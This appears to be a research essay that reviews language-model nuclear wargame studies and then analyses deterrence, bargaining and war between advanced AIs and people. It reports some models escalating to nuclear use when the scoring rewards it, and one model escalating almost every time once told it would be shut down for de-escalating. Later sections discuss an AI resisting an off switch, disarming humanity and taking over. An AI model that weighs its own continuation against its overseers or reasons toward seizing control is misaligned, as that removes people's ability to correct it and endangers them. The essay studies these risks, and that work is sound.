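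A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes the accident rule and the headlines that resulted from it. The rule could only make actions more extreme, and it took effect in 18 of the 21 games. The number of accidental wars therefore depends heavily on how Payne designed the rule.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from public hints to actual strikes. After nuclear use the figure was 18%, and a separate count in the appendix gives 4 cases in 28. These figures mostly measure compellence, since the opponent had already acted and would have had to retreat, though Payne presents them as a failure of deterrence. They don't count attacks that a threat deterred. Without knowing how often opponents backed down after conventional moves, we also can't tell whether nuclear threats made any difference.

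In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it was restrained even when losing, and in a typical game it went no further than moving nuclear weapons closer to the front. With a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear use in every game. Behind on the last turn of one game, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Its earlier restraint had also misled its opponents, and Gemini twice dismissed its warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked.

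As Payne acknowledges, the deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines from those without. In one, success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, defeat could mean execution for the country's leaders. But Payne mentions rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 still held back, so the deadline probably mattered.

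### What the rules rewarded

Payne's game largely left out the damage that is supposed to deter. Victory depended on territory, and a player lost nothing directly when its cities were destroyed. In terms of Fearon's bargaining model, war destroyed none of what the two sides were fighting over. One side's gain was exactly the other's loss, so no settlement could leave both better off than fighting. In the scenarios, backing down would also make allies defect or encourage challenges around the world. Under these rules a concession was a loss, so the lack of concessions is weak evidence that the models would reject a deal that benefited them.

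A surprise attack could also end the game before the victim could retaliate. If only one side chose all-out war, the difference between the two sides' actions could give that side enough territory to win immediately. In games with a deadline, neither side could retaliate for an action taken on the last turn. Real countries have no last turn, and a submarine that survives a first strike can still retaliate.

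The rules can't fully explain the results, though, because all three models played under the same rules and behaved differently. Claude never launched an all-out attack, even in the games it lost. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model without escalating very far. Payne suspects that this restraint came from training in which people reward answers they consider helpful and harmless, and that a deadline could overcome it. Outsiders can't check this explanation because they lack the details of OpenAI's training.

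Payne also argues that believable threats can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, each side assessed the other as highly credible, and the game ended in a knockout on turn 7. But this is a single game, and when GPT-5.2 played itself, each side also assessed the other as credible, yet the game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two games also used different scenarios.

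### Asking for advice instead of playing a game

Language models behaved much more calmly in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues released in 2026. It consists of 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed country faces a crisis, and the model recommends one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and added sentences to the scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

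In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

However, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of the nuclear answers came from such prompts, so an official who asked only once could easily get a nuclear recommendation that the model would not repeat. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in crises, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

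The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Mentioning a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because some countries, such as Pakistan, do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

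*Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary by Scale AI, which helped to build the benchmark, warns against using the results to rank models as advisers. One reason is that a model's behaviour in a crisis doesn't predict its behaviour elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### Why the two studies differ

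Part of the difference arises because Payne's percentages count every game in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and each game gave it many chances to do so. The games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independent of other turns, it would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games.

The two studies look more alike if we count choices instead of games. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at the level of nuclear use before the last turn of a game. Even if both players had also reached that level on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11%, including some that were only threats.

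A gap between the two studies remains, because at least 41% of choices in the tournament were nuclear actions, if hints and alerts count. Differences between the models can't fully explain it, since GPT-5.2 took part in both. The share of options that were nuclear doesn't explain it either, because it was lower in the tournament (10 of 30) than in the benchmark (two of five).

The opponent and the score are more likely explanations. In the benchmark, a model answered one question and got no information about what happened next. In the tournament, it faced an opponent that kept escalating, and the score showed that it was losing territory by holding back.

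Neither format is close to a real crisis. A government can ask for more information, consult its allies or make a private conditional offer, but the benchmark has no such options. Jensen and colleagues tested how much this mattered by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. The models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. When they chose it, across all the topics, they usually proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to one of them.

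### Goals, training and wording

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the goals in a game cause much of the escalation. In their wargames, AI players described their moves freely and set their own goals. Two nuclear-armed countries found ways out of a border crisis, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that country was then told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their early games were calmer than Payne's.

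Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame training text for models' failure to de-escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials tend to express doubts in private. Training text drawn from public sources would therefore contain mainly the threats.

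*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Nine models advised a country that could win by launching nuclear weapons at an enemy that had none. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was comfortably ahead, it launched in 40% of runs. This rose to 93% when it was also told to reason only in English, but was 37% when it was told to reason only in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs. Touchent thinks the Japanese text in its training may link nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

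Training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from one test to another.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | It can lose ground gradually | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | It loses if it is behind at the end | Every game |
| Touchent | A launch always wins, and the enemy can't retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |
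| Jensen and colleagues | It recommends an action, with no score or opponent | Under 2% of crisis answers |

The figures use different units, but they suggest that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons mainly when the game rewarded it. In Touchent's game, it launched even when it was certain to win anyway. That is evidence against a nuclear taboo in the model, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a threat of retaliation, because the game didn't include one.

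Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refuse to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. These models' behaviour in such games may therefore be a poor guide to the advice they would give an official who asked about a real war.

### Newer models

AI companies have since released newer versions of the main models in these studies. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test from November, included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and models from four other companies. In one scenario, an AI handling a minor naval incident could protest or escalate, and escalation carried a 10% risk of war. All five models always chose to protest. Fitoussi then added a sentence saying that parliament would permanently shut the AI down if it de-escalated again. With that sentence added, Grok, xAI's model, escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the others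 still protested almost every time.

Like the ruling faction in Powell's model, Grok stood to lose its position if it kept the peace, so a threat against the country might not deter it.

In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy an enemy missile battery in a crowded district. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never with the roles reversed. Fitoussi did not find this pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, so a result for one model may not apply even to another from the same company.

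Fitoussi also ran a game in which a nuclear strike scored better than restraint whatever the opponent did. The model from the French company Mistral destroyed its opponent even when the opponent had made no threat. But a player could win by striking first, as in Payne's tournament, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if retaliation were certain.

### A better test of deterrence

Language models lose nothing in a simulated nuclear war, and neither do human players, so the best comparison would be with people playing the same game. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues made this comparison. Panda and Reddie add that games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis.

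League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a fixed version of one model, changing the goals and the menu of options separately. Researchers could use the same design to vary how much damage war does. They could make all-out war score worse than surrender for both sides and ensure that the victim of a first strike could always retaliate. If a model stopped escalating as the damage increased, that would suggest that deterrence can work on it. If it kept escalating, that would be much stronger evidence against deterrence than anything in the tournament.

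Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures but can't establish that it is safe enough to inform real decisions. A model may, for instance, repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of how the war was going. A model that has learned from accounts of the Cuban missile crisis might similarly show restraint in a game that resembles it, but behave quite differently in a crisis without a close precedent.

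## Would advanced artificial agents deter one another?

The language models in these games acted as human governments, with nothing of their own at stake. A more advanced AI with lasting goals could itself be a party to a conflict, against people or other AIs. Rival states usually meet the conditions for deterrence without trying, but an AI might not.

| What deterrence needs | Rival states | AI agents |
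|---|---|---|
| Something valuable that an enemy can destroy | Cities and people | Data centres and power stations, if the AI needs them |
| No safe copy of it | Nobody can back up a city | Software is easy to copy, but chips and factories are not |
| A victim that can strike back at the right attacker | Hidden submarines, and missiles that satellites can trace | Surviving copies could strike back, but cyberattacks are hard to trace |
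| Similar estimates of strength | Past wars and counts of weapons | No past wars, and abilities that can change suddenly |
| Believable threats and promises | Alliances, troops abroad and reputation | Perhaps program code that others can inspect |

### What software can lose

During the Cold War, each superpower could hide weapons on submarines, but it could not hide the people in its cities. It could therefore always retaliate, but its enemy could always hurt it. An AI that runs as many copies may not have this weakness. Its surviving copies could retaliate, and if enough of them survived, the attack would have done the AI very little harm.

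However, a copy on a disk can do nothing without chips and electricity, and data centres and chip factories take years to build. How much losing them would matter to an AI depends partly on its rivals. An AI that planned over a billion years would lose only 0.000005% of that time if it spent fifty years rebuilding, but it would lose everything if a rival used those fifty years to take complete control. An AI might also care more about something other than its own survival, such as its users' safety, and an enemy could then threaten the users.

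An AI might also accept gambles that most people would refuse. Suppose it controls a tenth of some resource, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resource and give the AI a 20% chance of winning all that remains, but leave it with nothing if it lost. Fighting would give it 16% of the resource on average. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, would prefer this to the 10% it already has. A more cautious agent might value resources by the square root of the amount, so that four times as much is only twice as good. If the whole resource is worth 1 to this agent, keeping a tenth is worth 0.32 and fighting is worth 0.18, so it would stay at peace.

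The linear AI would still accept any offer above 0.16 rather than fight. The countries in Powell's bargaining model also value the prize linearly, so the damage thresholds calculated from the model apply to this AI too. But the AI would not share people's dread of losing everything. It would consider a one in a thousand chance of total loss only as bad as certainly losing a thousandth of what it has.

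Deterrence also depends on the victim knowing whom to punish. An AI could hide its role in a cyberattack by sending it through other people's computers. A victim that traced the attack to one copy of an AI might still not know whether to punish that copy, its developer or every AI of the same type.

### War between people and AI of similar strength

Goldstein considers AIs that can reason strategically, are about as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with people's. They could fight a war without a government, as guerrillas inside existing states. He assumes both sides are rational and still thinks there is a significant chance of war.

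People and an AI would find it hard to agree on who was stronger. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, and scores on multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to who would win one. Biological weapons might do nothing to an AI. People might also be overconfident, because many think of AI as a tool that could never fight. If people were certain of victory and the AI gave itself an even chance, they could reach a peaceful deal only if war would destroy at least a third of what they were fighting over.

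The balance of power would also keep changing. AI improves as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and it may improve faster once AI systems do the research. Goldstein cites Fearon's work suggesting that rational rivals can settle a gradual shift in power by bargaining, so sudden jumps may be the most dangerous changes. Even a compromise could shift the balance. An AI that accepted an off switch would be less able to resist the next demand, and people who allowed an AI to improve itself would soon face a stronger opponent.

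Once a war has started, both sides may want to limit it, but they need an obvious place to stop. Schelling called such places focal points, and his examples include the shore of an island and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

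Human enemies can often be that confident because both have cities, civilians and prisoners, so each can punish the other in kind. AIs may have none of these, and their data centres may be inside human cities. A nuclear attack could destroy the data centres and power grids that AIs run on, so Goldstein's further suggestion that nuclear weapons may be no more dangerous to AIs than other weapons seems doubtful. But people need the same power grids, so carrying out this threat would hurt them too.

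Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. He wants better tests of AI's military abilities and more research into how AI systems reason, to help the sides agree on how strong each one is. He would limit how fast AI improves, especially when AI systems do the improving. To create focal points, he suggests separating civilian from military AIs and giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also takes up the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published "price list", which could match each human city with a group of AI computers. Property rights and trade would give AIs more to lose from war. Giving AIs a place in democratic government might also make war less likely, since democracies rarely fight each other.

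Some of these remedies work against each other. A territory full of data centres would give AIs something to lose, but also a base to fight from. A limit on self-improvement is the kind of bargain that Goldstein says is hard to reach. He also proposes building AIs with very different designs so that they would find it harder to unite against people, but if AIs were divided, none could promise peace on behalf of the rest.

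### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein leaves out AI that is much more powerful than people, on the grounds that it would not bargain with us, just as people do not bargain with ants. Fearon's version of the bargaining model, which subtracts each side's own losses in a war from its chance of winning, explains why. If an AI has a 60% chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 20% of the prize by fighting, it will accept any share above 40%. If it has a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 0.1%, it will insist on at least 98.9%. People could then keep at most 1.1%, and if the AI would lose more than that by negotiating and policing the deal, it would do better to attack.

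Increasing the damage to people would not deter an AI from attacking, because deterrence depends on what the AI would lose. A much weaker side can still deter an attack if it can reliably hurt the stronger one, as North Korea does. But a sufficiently capable AI might be able to disarm people before they could use their weapons.

*The polarity problem* suggests that a world with several powerful AIs tends to be safer than a world with one. If the AIs were about equally strong, each would have a reason not to attack the others. That would not necessarily protect people, because the AIs could still cooperate against them. In 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union were strong enough to be wary of each other, but they agreed to divide Poland between them.

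### Keeping AI dependent on people

One proposal for restoring deterrence is to keep AI dependent on human labour for its survival. People would keep running the power stations, repairing the data centres and making the chips, so an AI that killed everyone would soon shut down. This would happen without anyone deciding to retaliate, so the AI would not be spared if people lost their nerve.

Suppose an AI receives half of an economy's output in peacetime. If it attacks, it has an 80% chance of seizing the whole economy and otherwise gets nothing. If output would fall by 60% without human workers, the AI can expect an attack to yield 32% of peacetime output, so it does better to stay at peace. If robots reduce that fall to 20%, the expected yield rises to 64%. The AI does better to attack whenever the fall is less than 37.5%.

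The main weakness of the proposal is that AI's need for human workers would probably not last, and so would not keep protecting people, because companies make money by replacing workers. An AI could also attack before it was fully independent, if it had enough spare parts to last until robots took over the work. As that point approached, people would have a reason to attack first, as in any preventive war.

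Also, the threat would protect people only from extinction. An AI that needed a million technicians could force them to work and would have no use for the other eight billion people. If people came to rely on AI for food and electricity, war would do more damage, but they would also find it harder to shut down a dangerous system.

### AIs that can inspect each other's code

Two AIs might be able to settle their disputes in a way that governments can't, by showing each other the programs that make their decisions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Programs that can read each other can avoid this if each follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is the same as this one, and otherwise cheat". Neither can then gain by changing its own program.

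In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni doubt that high capability alone would keep AIs from fighting. An AI might still have private information it preferred to hide, or be unable to make a believable promise. Two AIs might make incompatible demands. Some AIs might not see conflict as bad at all, for example if they wanted a rival to suffer.

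If agents can inspect each other's code, their threats could be more believable, as well as their promises. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to believable threats. The first to commit irrevocably to a demand can get its way, so each has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other. If both commit early without knowing about each other, their commitments may be incompatible.

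In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, and years later they find they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have achieved.

Agents can fight over a small difference in how they would divide a resource. Suppose A's value grows in proportion to its share, B's value grows with the square root of its share, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution gives A 66.7% of the resource, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 61.8%. If A has committed to the first and B to the second, neither can back down, and they will fight over about 5% of the resource.

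People rarely make such rigid commitments, and a sensible AI might see the danger. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and that it might expect to lose too much by waiting to commit until it was wiser. He isn't certain this is a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify studying it.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), argued that an AI could escape the problem by refusing to simulate its opponent until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster. That would cover the 5% dispute above, but not a case in which both sides demanded nearly everything.

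Whether inspection prevents war between two AIs depends partly on when it happens. If they inspect each other before committing to anything, they can compare their strength and make promises that both can check. If each has already committed, they may only learn that they are about to fight.

Inspection could also miss a hidden copy of an AI with different instructions, just as an arms inspector might miss a hidden missile. It would help much less in a conflict between AIs and people. People might learn to read an AI's reasoning, but a government has no code to show in return, so the AI would have to take the government's promises on trust.

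### Keeping the threat and removing the damage

Another way to avoid disaster is to make failed bargaining less destructive while letting both sides bargain as hard as before. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can either send an army to claim the desert or hold back. If both claim it, they fight, and each country gets a payoff of −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

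Suppose each representative claims the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium. War then breaks out 6.25% of the time, and each country gets 0.75 on average. The countries could instead agree to send representatives without armies, and to reward each one as if a clash between two claims were as bad as war. The representatives would have the same incentives, so they should make the same choices. But a clash would do no harm and leave each country with 1, so the average result would rise from 0.75 to 1.

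Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves no side worse off than under the old arrangement. The countries don't have to agree on a fair division or predict how often their representatives would claim the desert. But each has to be sure that the other has sent an unarmed envoy, because an army could take the desert and also invade the undefended country.

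In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, described two ways AIs could limit the harm from conflict. In one, AIs that failed to reach a deal would simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. In the other, an AI would build a successor that cared slightly more about a substitute goal than about the original one. The successor might care about a worthless digital token, for example, so that a blackmailer would threaten the token instead of people and nobody would get hurt if the blackmailer carried out the threat.

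But a side might demand more if it knew that failing to agree would do little damage. An AI that would ask for half of a resource when facing a real war might ask for 60% when facing a simulated one. Its rival would then have a reason to refuse the arrangement. Researchers at the Center want the arrangement to leave each side's demands unchanged, but they haven't settled how to define this. One test compares an AI's demands with those it would make if its rival refused to take part. A stricter test compares them with those it would make if it knew beforehand that the rival would refuse.

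*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) identifies conditions under which each AI would choose to join such an arrangement. In the paper's version, no AI ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the desert game, that would raise a country's worst possible result from −3 to 0. But each AI must be able to check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, and must not expect rivals that refuse the arrangement to bargain harder against AIs that accept it.

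Such exact checks may be impossible. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They also find that it can be computationally hard to work out whether a safe improvement exists.

The Center's researchers expect advanced AIs to use these methods by default, but they aren't sure. Two AIs might each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either could see what the other had done. A developer might also forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, so the AI couldn't adopt a substitute goal if it couldn't reach anyone in time. In the researchers' experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements.

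### Deterrence between civilizations

An extreme case is two alien civilizations that share no history and can't check each other's promises. Korhonen asks whether one would destroy the other just because it might become dangerous. A one-tonne spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light would hit with the energy of about 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, roughly half his estimate for all the world's nuclear weapons. So even a civilization that had been badly damaged might be able to retaliate.

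An attacker escapes punishment only if it finds every important target, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no third civilization willing to attack it in response. Korhonen multiplies the probabilities of these four conditions, which assumes the conditions are independent. The last column below shows the risk if they are instead all met or all unmet together.

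| Confidence in each condition | Risk of punishment if independent | Risk if all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 10% |
| 95% | 19% | 5% |
| 99% | 4% | 1% |

The conditions are probably linked to some extent, because good intelligence about the victim would help the attacker meet several of them. The risk at 95% confidence may therefore be well below 19%, but even a 5% risk is high if a single surviving spacecraft could ruin the attacker's planet.

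An attacker would also find it hard to achieve high confidence. Korhonen estimates that even if the galaxy contained a million civilizations, they would be about 200 light years apart on average. An attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived, and the target could have advanced greatly in that time. On Earth, nobody had flown even in a balloon 400 years ago. A more advanced civilization could also set up an apparently primitive one as a decoy to expose aggressors.

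Even a few survivors might eventually be able to take revenge. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen mistakenly gives a little over 700). That is still a short time for a civilization that attacked to secure its distant future.

The "dark forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, reaches the opposite conclusion. In the novel, civilizations hide and destroy any others they find, because they can't know each other's intentions and a weak neighbour may quickly become strong. If leaving a neighbour alone carries a 30% risk of destruction, a 19% risk of punishment for attacking it may look acceptable. Korhonen's calculation covers only the risk of attacking, so refuting this argument would require an estimate of the risk of waiting. A third civilization might also stay silent, since punishing the attacker would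 reveal its own position.

Korhonen points out that humanity's survival is hard to explain if distant civilizations could detect life-bearing planets and wanted to destroy potential rivals. This is some evidence against a nearby dark forest, though nobody would be here to notice if an attack had happened.

He also assumes that a civilization too advanced to fear its victim would have little reason to attack, because it could get resources more easily elsewhere. That may be true of visitors from another star, but the land, metal and electricity nearest to an AI built on Earth would belong to people.

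An essay excerpted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) gives a different reason to expect peace. It describes a hypothetical war between two civilizations that each control a whole galaxy, 2.5 million light years apart. Lasers would arrive without warning, but by then the attacker's information about the targets' positions would be five million years old. Fast projectiles could correct their course on the way, but at 90% of the speed of light they would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch, and a defender would only have to push them slightly off course. Invasion ships would have to carry fuel for slowing down, and as they slowed, their exhaust would point towards the defenders.

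A civilization spread across billions of moving habitats could therefore survive, and an attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain. Even an AI that valued resources linearly would do better to use its own galaxy. This kind of peace doesn't depend on retaliation, because the essay's attacker holds back on the expectation that most of its own weapons would miss or be stopped. Korhonen's attacker fears retaliation, since no defence is certain to stop every weapon sent in revenge.

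Defenders also have this advantage only if they have already spread out. Planets follow predictable orbits, so a distant laser could hit Earth without warning, and a hostile neighbour would have a reason to attack before people left Earth. The advantage is smaller at shorter distances. AIs on Earth could observe and attack each other's data centres within a fraction of a second, so distance would give them almost no protection.
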